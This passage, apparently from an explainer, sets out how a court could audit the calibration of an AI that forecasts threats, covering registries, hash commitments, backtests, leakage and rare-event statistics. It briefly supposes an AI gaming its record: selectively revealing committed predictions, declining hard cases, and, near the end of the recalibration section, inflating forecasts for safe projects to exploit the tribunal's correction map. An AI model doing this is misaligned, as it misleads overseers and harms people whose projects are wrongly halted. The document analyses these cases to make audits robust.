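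Voiding predictions can make a bad forecaster look good. The AI in the earlier example gives each of the 100 risky projects a 60% chance of harm when the true chance is 20%. If 20 of them end in harm and the reviewers void 67 of the 80 false alarms as "unclear", 33 cases remain. Harm occurred in 61% of them, so the AI appears almost perfectly calibrated.

The registry can guard against this by publishing the number of voids at each probability and calculating the harm rate twice, first counting every void as no harm and then as harm. With 67 voids, the rate could be anywhere from 20% to 87%, too wide a range to help the tribunal much. With five voids and 19 confirmed harms, it would be between 19% and 24%. The registry can treat disputed cases the same way until someone settles them. But if the deadline has passed and the inspectorate has checked and found no release, the entry should count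 as no harm. Otherwise a forecaster could keep its false alarms open indefinitely.

### When nobody enforces the registered claim

Medicine has used registries the longest, and its experience shows that registration alone is not enough. Before a clinical trial starts, researchers register the outcomes they will measure, such as deaths within a year. *Outcome switching* means reporting different outcomes afterwards without disclosing the change. A prevention AI would do the same if it registered a prediction of a pathogen release and then counted inspectors' discovery of a faulty freezer as a success.

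*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals had endorsed guidelines that require authors to declare any change to a trial's planned outcomes, and *COMPare* counted declared changes as correct. Even so, the trials correctly reported only 76% of their 97 primary outcomes and 55% of their 818 secondary ones. They also added 365 undeclared outcomes, more than five per trial.

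The project sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials with discrepancies, and the journals published 23 of these letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. Not every discrepancy misleads readers, and some editors argued that they should use their own judgement about which outcomes to report. But the discrepancies show that registration did not guarantee faithful reporting.

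The checks were possible partly because trial registries keep old versions. Researchers can amend an entry after a trial has begun. When an entry had changed, the project used the registry's archive to find the last version from before the trial started. A court's registry would need a similar history, someone assigned to compare each claimed success with the original entry, and a rule that the original entry takes precedence if the two conflict.

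### Dating a secret prediction

Some predictions have to stay secret for a while. Announcing a 20% chance that a particular laboratory will leak a pathogen could ruin an innocent laboratory or warn someone planning a release. A *cryptographic commitment* lets the AI fix its prediction publicly without disclosing it. The AI runs the text through a *hash function*, which turns a document of any length into a short string called a *hash*, and publishes only the hash. Changing one letter of the document changes the hash completely, and with a sound function nobody can find two documents with the same hash. When the AI later releases the text, anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one. As *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) explains, a match shows that the document existed in that form by the time of the commitment.

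A plain hash may not keep a prediction secret. Brown University's *Not concealing* points out that when there are few possible messages, an outsider can hash each one and look for a match. There are only 101,000 ways to pair one of the tribunal's 1,000 projects with a whole-number percentage, and a laptop could try them all almost instantly. Adding a long random string, called a *salt*, to the text before hashing prevents this. The AI releases the salt along with the text.

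The hash function must also make it impractical to create different documents with the same hash. In *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections* (November 2007), Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger published a hash of what they said was a correct prediction. They had in fact prepared twelve documents with the same hash, each naming a different winner, by using a PlayStation 3 to exploit a known weakness in MD5, a hash function then in wide use. Newer functions do not have this weakness, but a registry that runs for decades may need to replace its original function. A page from DIMACS, a research centre at Rutgers University, describes how to renew a time-stamp by stamping the document and its old certificate together under a new system before the old one fails.

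A larger problem than code-breaking is that a commitment proves that a prediction existed, but not that it was the only one. For each project, an AI could publish one hash for "1% chance of harm" and another for "99%", wait for the outcome and reveal whichever prediction turned out better. Its revealed predictions would have a Brier score of 0.0001 without it knowing anything about the projects. It could also make one prediction and not reveal it if it was wrong. Commenters on *A sealed prediction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that nearly eight years later its author had still not revealed the text behind the hash. One said they had seen many such hashes but had never seen anyone reveal the prediction.

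### An independent custodian

An independent custodian can stop forecasters from choosing which predictions to reveal. The custodian receives every prediction, gives it the next number in an unbroken sequence and publishes its hash immediately. It accepts only one prediction per project per period, apart from revisions under the same number, and opens every entry on a date fixed in advance. If an entry never opens, anyone can see the gap. The service in *Sealed predictions a solution* does part of this. It stores the encrypted text, publishes it automatically on the reveal date and does not let users delete claims, so nobody can make many similar predictions and keep only the best one.

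The custodian could cheat too. Including the hash of each entry in the next lets anyone who checks the chain detect a removed or reordered entry. But *AuditWeave* (2026), which describes a record-keeping system for AI-assisted work, acknowledges that whoever controls the storage could change an entry and recompute the rest of the chain. Copies of the latest hash must therefore be kept where the custodian cannot alter them. Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020) describes a company, Surety, that has run such a chain since 1995 and prints its current hash in the *New York Times*. Surety uses ideas from *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991), in which Haber and Stornetta proposed methods intended to work even if the time-stamping service was dishonest. *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures* later showed that a user and a service working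 together could still backdate documents under Haber and Stornetta's scheme. So even with a hash chain, the custodian should have no stake in the AI's reputation.

In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) built a public registry of this kind for AI forecasts. In each round, AI agents forecast about seven yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. They post salted hashes of their probabilities on a blockchain before a deadline and reveal the probabilities afterwards. Software reads the outcomes from the settlement system Polymarket uses and leaves out unresolved questions. The paper's leaderboard comes from a simulation that uses real models' names only as placeholders, so it does not yet measure how well those models forecast.

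Each agent can make only one commitment per round, and the paper claims that nobody can selectively report the resulting record. That may be true of a single agent, but because anyone can register, a developer could enter 20 agents that are no better than the market. If their results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass a standard 5% test for beating the market, and the developer can advertise that one. A court's custodian would need to know who controls each forecaster.

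### When the model is updated

The tribunal's forecasting AI will probably change between 2027 and 2028. Developers often replace models, and between replacements they change the models' instructions, tools and data sources. If the tribunal has a year of scored forecasts from one version and a new version takes over, it is not obvious whether the old version's record applies to the new one.

Starting a new record for each version is cautious but leaves little to score. With three versions a year, each would be scored on only about ten harms, even if the tribunal halted nothing. A developer could also escape a bad record by releasing an update. If the record belongs to the developer instead, a new version inherits a reputation based on earlier versions' forecasts. Foresight Arena attaches each record to a blockchain address, and a single setting in its reference software determines which company's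 model makes the forecasts. An agent could therefore build its reputation with one model and then switch to another.

A registry can support both views if every entry names the exact version and retired versions' records stay linked to their successors'. To find out how much of the old record applies to the new version, the developer can run the two side by side for a few months, registering both versions' predictions for every project but sending only the old version's to the tribunal. Part of the comparison doesn't require outcomes. If the two versions' predictions fall on the same side of the 15% threshold for 990 of the 1,000 projects, the old record is a good guide to which projects the new version would have halted, and experts can examine the other ten. If the versions disagree on 200 projects, the new one needs its own record.

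Corrections for an AI's past errors are especially risky to carry over to a new version. Suppose the tribunal has learned to read the overstating AI's "60%" as 20% and its "5%" as 1%. An update then fixes the exaggeration, so the AI correctly gives the risky projects 20%. A tribunal still using the old correction would read this as about 6% and halt no projects. Mandel and Barnes raise the same concern about human analysts. Policymakers who have learned to adjust for an agency's caution need to know when the agency starts making the adjustment itself.

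The tribunal also needs to know that the model version named in an entry made the forecast. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes how a company can publish a cryptographic commitment to its model during an audit and later prove that the same model produced a given answer, without disclosing the model. Such a proof would reveal a swapped model, but not necessarily new instructions or a new data source. Those can change a forecast just as much, so the custodian should require a hash of them as well.

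## Auditing calibration on resolved past cases

A registry that opens in January 2027 won't contain a full year of outcomes until 2028, and the tribunal may have to rule on requests before then. An auditor can produce a record sooner by running a *backtest*, which means giving the AI old cases, withholding what happened, and scoring its answers. A backtest is weaker evidence than a live registry because the auditor has to reconstruct what the AI could have known at the time, and mistakes in the reconstruction usually make the AI look better than it is.

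Suppose an auditor tests the tribunal's AI on the 1,000 projects that were running on 1 January 2026, with a deadline of 31 December 2026. The tribunal had no power to halt projects that year, so the auditor can see how every project turned out.

### Drawing the cases

The auditor should start from a list that existed on the forecast date, such as the licensing office's register for 1 January 2026, and include every project on it or a random sample. Questions written by working backwards from known incidents can give away their answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of test questions that researchers generated from news reports. One asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask in October. Even weak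 classifiers answered over 80% of the dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly because the wording gave so much away.

A question's deadline can also reveal its answer. In 2021 someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A forecaster who is given this question in a 2025 test, and knows that every question in it has been resolved, can deduce that she died before then, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026.

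Long deadlines bias an audit even if the AI deduces nothing. Suppose the AI correctly gives a 20% chance of harm to each of 100 projects with a two-year deadline, and the harms are spread evenly over the two years. After one year, about 10 projects have caused harm and 90 are still open. If the auditor adds only those 10 to a set of 100 older projects, of which 20 caused harm, the harm rate is 30 out of 110, or 27%, and the AI seems to have understated the risk. If the auditor also counts the 90 open projects as harmless, the rate is 30 out of 200, or 15%, and the AI seems to have overstated it.

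In *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, Lehmann (2025) measured this effect on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Of the 2,018 questions with known outcomes in August 2024, only 35 had deadlines still in the future. Including those 35 raised the frequency of events for a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points. A shift of that size would more than double the apparent harm rate among the tribunal's 900 low-risk projects.

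The bias can also rank a worse forecaster above a better one. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) simulated forecasts of when 10,000 products would fail. After four months, about 21% had failed. When only the forecasts for those products were scored, a forecaster who habitually predicted failure too early beat one who had the same information and used it perfectly. Scoring only resolved cases would favor an alarmist AI in the same way.

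The simplest remedy is to drop every case whose deadline has not passed, including those that have already ended in harm. If too few remain, the auditor can ask the AI for the chance of harm within six months, one year and two years, and score the shorter forecasts now. Lehmann points out that nobody can properly judge the US Geological Survey's 2008 earthquake forecasts for California until 2038, because they gave only 30-year totals. Asking instead for the expected time until harm does not help. Taggart and colleagues prove that, under general conditions, no scoring method reliably favors an honest answer while some cases are still open.

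### Fixing the outcome definition

Before looking at any results, the auditor writes down what counts as harm and who decides whether it occurred. If the records measure a proxy for the harm, such as arrests for crime, the AI's probabilities can look too high or too low. Suppose inspectors detect only half of all pathogen releases. Projects with a true 20% chance of a release will then have a recorded harm rate of 10%, and the auditor will conclude that a perfectly calibrated AI overstates the risk by a factor of two.

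Worse, the audit may confirm an error. If inspectors find twice as many releases at university laboratories as at private ones only because they visit the universities more often, an AI trained on their reports will rate universities as twice as risky. An auditor who scores the AI against the same reports will find it well calibrated.

Errors in recording outcomes matter more when harm is rare. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1% to 5% when an AI search tool determines what happened. If the auditor records 1% of harmless projects as harmful and 1% of harmful projects as harmless, the harm rate among the 900 low-risk projects will appear to be about 2% instead of 1%. The increase would come from harmless projects recorded as harmful, so a person should check every recorded harm, which is manageable when there are only a few dozen.

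### Hiding the outcomes

An AI may have learned the outcomes of past cases in training. Developers publish a cutoff date for each model's knowledge, but Paleka and colleagues caution that this date marks when answers become unreliable and does not guarantee that the model knows nothing about later events. They asked a version of GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff was October 2023, for the date Joe Biden met Xi Jinping that year, and it answered that there was no public record of a meeting. When they told the model that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. It may have guessed, since the press had already discussed a visit, but an auditor would not want to assume that it did.

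Telling the model to disregard what it knows is not enough. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites research in which models instructed to "forget" later events still forecast differently from models that had never learned of them. The safest choice is to use only events that happened after the model's release. For a new model, this may leave only a few months of cases.

Internet searches are another source of leaks, even with a date limit. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, and the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. Even if the pages' dates are correct, today's search engines may rank them higher because of what happened later.

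In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) took considerable care to keep later information from the AI agents they tested. They asked the agents 287 questions as of 1 July 2026. The agents could search about 20 million news pages captured before that date, and live web pages that another AI had screened for later information. The screening AI saw neither the question nor the answer, because a screener that knows the answer can remove legitimate evidence. One earlier system withheld an award prediction published two days before the announcement because the prediction turned out to be right.

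The screener in the new test withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. When the researchers had it recheck 3,087 pages with more effort, it found that 14 pages it had let through disclosed later events. They also ran every model without search. The best one did only slightly better than always answering 50%, so the models did not seem to have memorized the outcomes. An auditor can run a similar check by giving the AI only the projects' names. If it can pick out the harmful ones, it has probably memorized their outcomes.

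Case files can also contain information from after the forecast date. The energy company Enron restated its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and Paleka and colleagues note that many databases no longer hold the original figures. A laboratory's file may likewise contain a safety rating that someone revised after a leak. The auditor needs the file as it stood on the forecast date, and can get it only if the licensing office keeps old versions.

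Finally, the developer may already have used the cases to improve the system. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes how forecasting start-ups rerun their systems on snapshots of past data and learn from the mistakes. This is a sensible way to build a forecaster, but the auditor must then test it on cases the developer hasn't used.

These problems are why some forecasters discount backtests altogether. *AI forecasting in 2026* argues against trusting the published claims that AIs beat the best human forecasters, because those claims rest on backtests and many of the papers acknowledge leaks.

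### Collecting the probabilities

The auditor runs the exact version of the AI that the tribunal uses, with the same instructions and tools, and records a final probability for every case before looking at the outcomes. The auditor also needs a rule for refusals. In the test by Wang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol declined to answer some questions, mostly about politics, and the researchers scored each model only on the questions it answered. If an audit of threats did the same, an AI could improve its score by declining the hard cases. Scoring every refusal as a forecast of the base rate removes most of that benefit.

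Cases from a single year may also depend on a shared cause. Paleka and colleagues give the example of political forecasts made before an evenly balanced election. A forecaster that assumes one party will win has a 50% chance of scoring extremely well on every question that depends on the result, and is more likely to top the rankings than an honest forecaster. If ten developers submit AIs for an audit that uses only 2026 cases, the winner may be the AI that happened to assume, correctly, that a popular brand of laboratory filter was faulty. Using cases from several years makes such luck less likely to decide the ranking.

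### Plotting stated against observed frequency

The auditor can now draw a *reliability diagram*, with the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share of cases that ended in harm on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal, apart from random variation. Points below the diagonal mean the AI overstated the risk.

To allow for chance, the auditor adds a band showing how far the points could plausibly stray if the AI were calibrated. If 100 projects each have an independent 20% chance of harm, the expected number of harms is 20, but anything from 12 to 28 would be unremarkable. Here are the figures for the honest AI and the one that overstates:

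| AI | Stated | Projects | Harms expected if calibrated | 95% range | Harms observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1% | 900 | 9 | 4–15 | 9 |
| Honest | 20% | 100 | 20 | 12–28 | 20 |
| Overstating | 5% | 900 | 45 | about 32–58 | 9 |
| Overstating | 60% | 100 | 60 | 50–69 | 20 |

Both of the overstating AI's points fall far below the band. Chance can't plausibly explain that, at least if the projects are independent. If one faulty filter could cause twenty leaks at once, the bands would have to be wider.

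A common summary of the diagram is the *expected calibration error*, the average vertical distance between the points and the diagonal, weighted by the number of cases at each point. For the overstating AI it is 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.40, or 0.076. That looks small for an AI that gives 60% when it should give 20%, because the 900 low-risk projects, where its error is only four percentage points, have 90% of the weight. The tribunal should ask for the diagram itself and look at the points near 15%.

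The less useful forecaster can also have the lower calibration error. Paleka and colleagues imagine an election for pope among 100 cardinals. Giving each a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, since one in 100 wins. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the others. One of the five wins, so candidates given a 10% chance won 20% of the time, and the calibration looks worse. But this forecaster's Brier score is 0.0085, better than the 0.0099 for the uniform forecast. An audit should therefore report a proper score next to the calibration diagram.

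### Comparing the AI with a baseline and with people

The auditor then compares the AI's score with the scores of other methods the tribunal could have used. The base rate and a simple checklist are baselines that are easy to produce. A more demanding baseline is a group of experienced inspectors who state their own probabilities from the same files, with the same evidence cut-off.

If a file already contains an inspector's risk rating, the AI can match the inspectors by repeating it. Public tests of AI forecasters have the same problem. ForecastBench, one of the best known, takes some of its questions from prediction markets and gives entrants the market price. In *The copier line*, a pseudonymous forum post, Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 entrants did worse than the price they were given and that, after allowing for the 527 forecasters tested, none reliably beat it. Paleka and colleagues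 recommend measuring an AI's edge over the human forecast, in which case the AI may as well see that forecast. The tribunal would then give the AI the inspector's rating and score how much the AI's probability improves on it.

### What audits of pretrial tools have found

Audits of criminal risk tools mostly report the AUC. The pretrial tools' AUCs range from 0.64 to 0.73, so they rank about two out of three pairs correctly, compared with four out of five for the tribunal's honest AI.

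In reviews collected by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, AUCs for tools used in sentencing vary more widely, from 0.42, which is worse than guessing, to 0.82. In studies of more than 500 people, they range from 0.57 to 0.75, so small samples probably account for some of the extremes. An older analysis of 68 studies in thirteen countries found averages of 0.66 for offending in general, 0.72 for violent offending and 0.74 for sexual offending.

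None of this tells a judge whether "30%" means 30%, because the AUC measures only discrimination. It is hard to excuse that so few validation studies report calibration, since anyone who has stated probabilities and outcomes for an AUC also has what they need for a reliability diagram. (Both measures leave out people whom judges detained, since nobody knows what they would have done.)

### How well AI forecasters do

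AI systems now forecast public events about as well as very good human forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. The best system came from the company Cassi AI. The institute collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AIs were compared with a snapshot of past human performance. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the Forecasting Research Institute lists the same caveat and plans a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

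Metaculus avoids the problem by having people and AIs forecast in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily produce. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

These contests rank accuracy, and accurate forecasters can still be poorly calibrated. In the backtest by Wang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had similar Brier scores, equivalent to about 0.173 and 0.181, but their expected calibration errors were 0.058 and 0.110. The smaller error may be mostly chance, because with 287 questions in ten groups, a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose probabilities were spread evenly from 0% to 100% would have an average error of about 0.06. Chance is a less likely explanation for Claude Opus 5.5's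 error. Its forecasts were off by 11 percentage points on average, and an error of that size near the tribunal's threshold could decide whether a project continues. Older models did worse. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* cites a 2025 study of 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, in which leading models were systematically overconfident and most scored worse than a forecast of the base rate would have.

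Nobody has shown that skill on public questions carries over to threat assessment, and there are reasons to doubt that it does so fully. More than half of the ForecastBench questions that Paleka and colleagues examined concerned security and defense, but nearly all of those came from templates about the amount of armed conflict in a region. An AI can be good at predicting whether clashes in a country will increase next month without being able to tell which of 1,000 laboratories will have an accident. Forecasts about a particular laboratory also can't draw on a market price or much press coverage. The tribunal's deadlines are long, whereas the ForecastBench questions resolved by March 2026 were mostly short-range, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

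The agents' mistakes in the 2026 backtest are also worrying for a court. Searching for evidence improved their scores overall, but it helped little or did harm on geopolitical questions, where much of the available material was commentary. Wang and colleagues read some of the failures and found agents trusting a specific social media rumor over a newer official statement, and applying a correct fact about one case to a different one. A prevention AI that made the second mistake might count one laboratory's accident record against a different laboratory.

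Every threat probability is also conditional on the tribunal making no order. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a November 2026 blog post from Astral Codex Ten, says that AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The institute is working on a new measurement, and part of its research uses Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from the same point with one thing changed. Until there are results from real cases, a good ForecastBench score can justify the expense of auditing an AI on laboratory projects, but it can't replace the audit. Wang and colleagues likewise warn against treating their benchmark as evidence that a system is fit for high-stakes use.

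### Fitting a correction map

Besides a grade, an audit can give the tribunal a *correction map*, a rule for converting the AI's stated probabilities into how often the predicted events have actually occurred. The overstating AI's map has two entries, which convert "60%" to 20% and "5%" to 1%. Applying such a map is called *recalibration*.

Real forecasts take many values, so the auditor has to fit a curve. One method, *isotonic regression*, uses the merging procedure that Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend for grouping forecasts. Suppose 6 of the 40 projects forecast at 40% ended in harm, or 15%, but only 4 of the 40 forecast at 50% did, or 10%. Because the higher forecast has the lower harm rate, the method merges the two groups and assigns both the combined rate of 10 out of 80, or 12.5%. Taggart and colleagues use a version of this method to correct forecasts of how soon an event will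 occur. Isotonic regression needs many cases because it estimates each step of the curve from the outcomes in that group alone.

With fewer cases, the auditor can fit a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

Corrected log-odds = a + b × stated log-odds

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). For the overstating AI, a is −1.77 and b is 0.96. Since b is close to 1, the AI in effect multiplies the odds of harm by between five and six, whatever the project.

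The choice of curve can decide a case, because the audit contains no forecasts between 5% and 60%, and the stated probability that corresponds to the tribunal's 15% threshold falls in that gap. The smooth curve puts it at 51%, while a straight line between the two known points puts it at 46%. If the AI later gives a project 48%, the curve corrects that to 14% and the line to 16%, so a tribunal using the curve would let the project run and one using the line would halt it. The auditor should mark the gap on the calibration map, and the tribunal should not treat the corrected value of a forecast in the gap as a measurement.

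Even the measured points are uncertain. Twenty harms in 100 projects are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 13% to 29%, so the audit doesn't quite establish that a forecast of "60%" corresponds to a true rate above the threshold. The auditor should also fit the map on one set of years and test it on another, since a flexible curve will always look good on the cases used to fit it.

### When the map stops holding

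An update to the AI or a change in the world can make a correction map wrong. Suppose laboratories install better filters that cut the true risk of the 100 risky projects from 20% to 10%, but the AI doesn't take the filters into account. The AI still outputs 60%, so the tribunal still reads the risk as 20% and halts 100 projects whose risk is now below its threshold. A map fitted on laboratory cases may also fail for bank transfers. The tribunal needs a new audit whenever the AI, the type of case or the base rate changes noticeably.

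The map can also fail because the AI knows about it. Suppose an AI believes a project has a 20% chance of causing harm. If it reports 20% and the tribunal applies the straight-line version of the map, the figure becomes about 6%, and the project continues. To convey its real belief, the AI has to report 60%. But if the registry scores the uncorrected figures, the AI loses points for reporting the only figure the tribunal would interpret correctly. To avoid this, the registry should score the corrected figure, which is the one the tribunal acts on.

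An AI that cares more about winning halts than about its score could still exploit this correction. Once it knows that the tribunal treats "60%" as 20%, it can say "60%" about 100 of the safe projects too, bringing the total to 200. Only about 21 of those would cause harm if left alone, so "60%" would now mean 10.5%, and a fresh audit would put it below the threshold. But the tribunal would already have halted all 200 projects using the old map, so the outcomes that could have exposed the change would never occur.

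## Why rare threats make a record hard to read

The tribunal's projects are unusually dangerous, with about 29 harms expected in a year without halts. A prevention AI that monitors bank accounts or messages would be looking for something much rarer, so most of its alarms would be false even if it worked well. Its record would also contain few harms to check its probabilities against.

### Why most alarms are false

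Suppose an AI monitors a million accounts, of which 100 (1 in 10,000) belong to people planning an attack. It flags 99% of those accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. That makes 99 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only about 1% of its alarms are right. The same detector would do much better where threats are more common:

| Base rate | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 2.9% (the tribunal's projects) | 75% |
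| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% |

If 1 in 10,000 accounts poses a real threat, the AI can wrongly flag at most about 1 in 1,800 harmless accounts if 15% of its alarms are to be right, as the tribunal's threshold requires. If half of its alarms are to be right, it can wrongly flag at most about 1 in 10,000.

Whether it is fair to say that this AI is wrong 99 times out of 100 depends on the probability it stated. If it gave each flagged account a 1% chance of leading to an attack, and 99 of the 10,098 flagged accounts did, it was almost perfectly calibrated. If it stated 99% because it catches 99% of threats, it overstated the risk about a hundredfold by confusing the chance that a dangerous account is flagged with the chance that a flagged account is dangerous.

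An accurate estimate of 1% is also useful. The flagged accounts make up about 1% of the total but include 99 of the 100 attackers, so having an officer spend a few minutes on each may well be justified. Freezing them all wouldn't be, because the tribunal would freeze about 101 harmless accounts for every dangerous one.

### How many cases a record needs

Suppose an AI reports that fewer than 1 in 1,000 laboratories of a certain type will release a pathogen in a year, and the tribunal wants to check this. If the true chance of a release is r, the chance that n independent laboratories all get through the year without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when rn is about 3, which gives the *rule of three*:

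Harm-free cases needed ≈ 3 ÷ the rate to be excluded

To exclude a release rate above 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, the tribunal needs about 3,000 cases with no releases. At 1,000 cases a year, that takes three years, and excluding a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes thirty. If one release occurs, the tribunal needs about 4,700 cases to exclude a rate above 1 in 1,000, and if two occur, it needs about 6,300.

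Exaggeration is just as hard to detect. Suppose the AI gives each laboratory a 1 in 1,000 chance of a release when the true chance is 1 in 100,000. After 1,000 cases there has probably been no release, but there would also be none 37% of the time if the AI's figure were correct. The figure becomes hard to defend only after about 3,000 cases without a release.

A tribunal might have to act on such small probabilities if the harm were severe enough. Its 15% threshold is right if missing a harm is 5.7 times as bad as halting needlessly. If missing a harm were 999 times as bad, the right threshold would be 0.1%, and the tribunal would need to know whether threats the AI rates at 0.1% happen about 0.1% of the time rather than 0.01%. More severe harms therefore call for lower thresholds, and it takes more cases to check the AI's figures near a lower threshold.

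Measuring a rate takes even more cases than ruling one out. The precision depends mainly on the number of harms, and estimating a rate to within 20% either way takes about 100 of them. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, that means about a million cases.

These figures assume independent cases, as do the bands on a reliability diagram. If every laboratory uses a filter that fails only in extreme heat, 3,000 harm-free cases from three mild summers count as closer to three independent observations than to 3,000.

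### Catastrophes expected once a century

Under the rule of three, ruling out a rate above one catastrophe per century with 95% confidence would take 300 years without a catastrophe. A shorter record is weak evidence. A decade without a catastrophe has a 90% chance if catastrophes happen once a century on average, and a 99% chance if they happen once a millennium. If one AI puts the risk at 1% a year and another puts it at 0.1%, a judge could serve a whole career without seeing an outcome that favored either estimate much.

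Engineers met this problem when they began to put software in control of aircraft. Regulators wanted catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how much confidence a period without failures can justify. For an observer who starts with no information about the failure rate, they derived this formula:

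Chance of a further time t without failure = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

Here t₀ is the time the system has already run without failing. After ten years without a failure, the chance of another ten is 50%, and the chance of another hundred is only 9%. An observer who has other grounds for thinking the system safe can be more optimistic, but then most of the confidence comes from those grounds. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, someone who tests a system for 1,000 hours (about six weeks) and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million hours (114 years) must practically have believed this before the test began.

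Testing many copies of a system at once shortens the wait for a rare failure, but the wait can still be too long to be useful. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The expected wait for the first failure is about 1.14 million years with one copy running continuously and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Even then, a single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate. A tribunal assessing the risk of a catastrophe that would affect a whole country can't shorten the wait this way, because there is only one copy of the country to observe.

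Computer simulations can provide more cases. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) acknowledge in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. But the doubt then shifts to whether the simulation and the method of judging its results are trustworthy. Even if an AI forecast a million simulated epidemics well, the tribunal would still not know how often real ones start, because the simulation's designers chose the rate in the simulation.

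They also say that how much anyone can establish about reliability depends on the system and the available evidence, so their work doesn't imply a fixed limit. If a requirement exceeds what can be established, they advise treating the decision as one about acceptable risk instead of stretching the evidence. For a tribunal, that would mean admitting that the AI's record doesn't settle whether a 1% annual risk of catastrophe is real, and deciding on other grounds whether to act on it.

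### Judging a forecaster only on disasters

When harms are rare, people tend to examine a forecaster's record only after one occurs. This leaves forecasters with a choice between being accurate and exaggerating the risk so that they look better when a disaster happens. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) is named after this choice.

In the tribunal example, suppose an inquiry examines only the 29 projects that caused harm in a year without halts. The honest AI gave 20 of them a 20% chance of harm and the other nine 1%, for an average of 14%. The overstating AI gave the same two groups 60% and 5%, for an average of 43%. The inquiry would conclude that the overstating AI predicted the harm much better, although its Brier score over all thousand projects is far worse.

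Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the same reversal with 10,000 simulated outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and random noise. One forecaster knew the predictable part and stated it. Another added a large constant to every forecast. Over all the cases, the first had an average error of 0.64 and the second 2.51. When the researchers counted only the highest 5% of outcomes, the second had the lower average error, 1.16 against 1.35. The reversal disappeared when the outcomes were mostly predictable, so the problem is worst for events that nobody can forecast well.

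It also appeared in real data on the US economy from 1985 to 2011. A model that adapted to changing conditions forecast growth better overall than a simpler one, but looked worse when the researchers scored only the weakest 10% or so of quarters. When they scored only quarters of high inflation, forecasts made a year ahead even looked better than those made during the quarter itself.

Courts can also make the mistake of judging a probability by a single outcome. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter over the lack of a warning before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. The Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld a reduced sentence for the official. Whatever each of them did wrong, one earthquake could not show whether experts who thought a major earthquake unlikely had misjudged the odds.

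A developer can exploit the same habit when selling a forecasting system. In Aitken, Tippett and colleagues (2026), *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts*, a hypothetical company shows that its model predicted the start of each of the last three large floods to within a day. An agency invests in the system and prepares for the next flood it predicts, but no flood comes. The model had predicted ten large floods over a period when only three occurred, and the company had never counted the false alarms. The paper recommends scoring forecasts on a regular schedule, such as every week, instead of scoring only those made just before known floods.

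The joke somewhat understates the model's value. Suppose the ten predictions came from ten years of weekly forecasts. Floods then started in 3 of about 520 weeks, or 0.6%, but in 3 of the 10 weeks the model flagged, or 30%. A model that can identify weeks with fifty times the usual risk is valuable if it gives the probability of a flood in those weeks as 30%. The agency mistakenly treated each prediction as nearly certain, which it could have avoided if the company had disclosed all ten.

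Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, recommends grouping cases by what the forecaster stated, as a reliability diagram does, and never by what happened. In his example of supermarket sales, every item that sold no units was over-forecast, because forecast sales can't be below zero. Similarly, the honest AI's figure was too low for every project that caused harm and too high for every other project, as any forecaster's would be unless they were certain.

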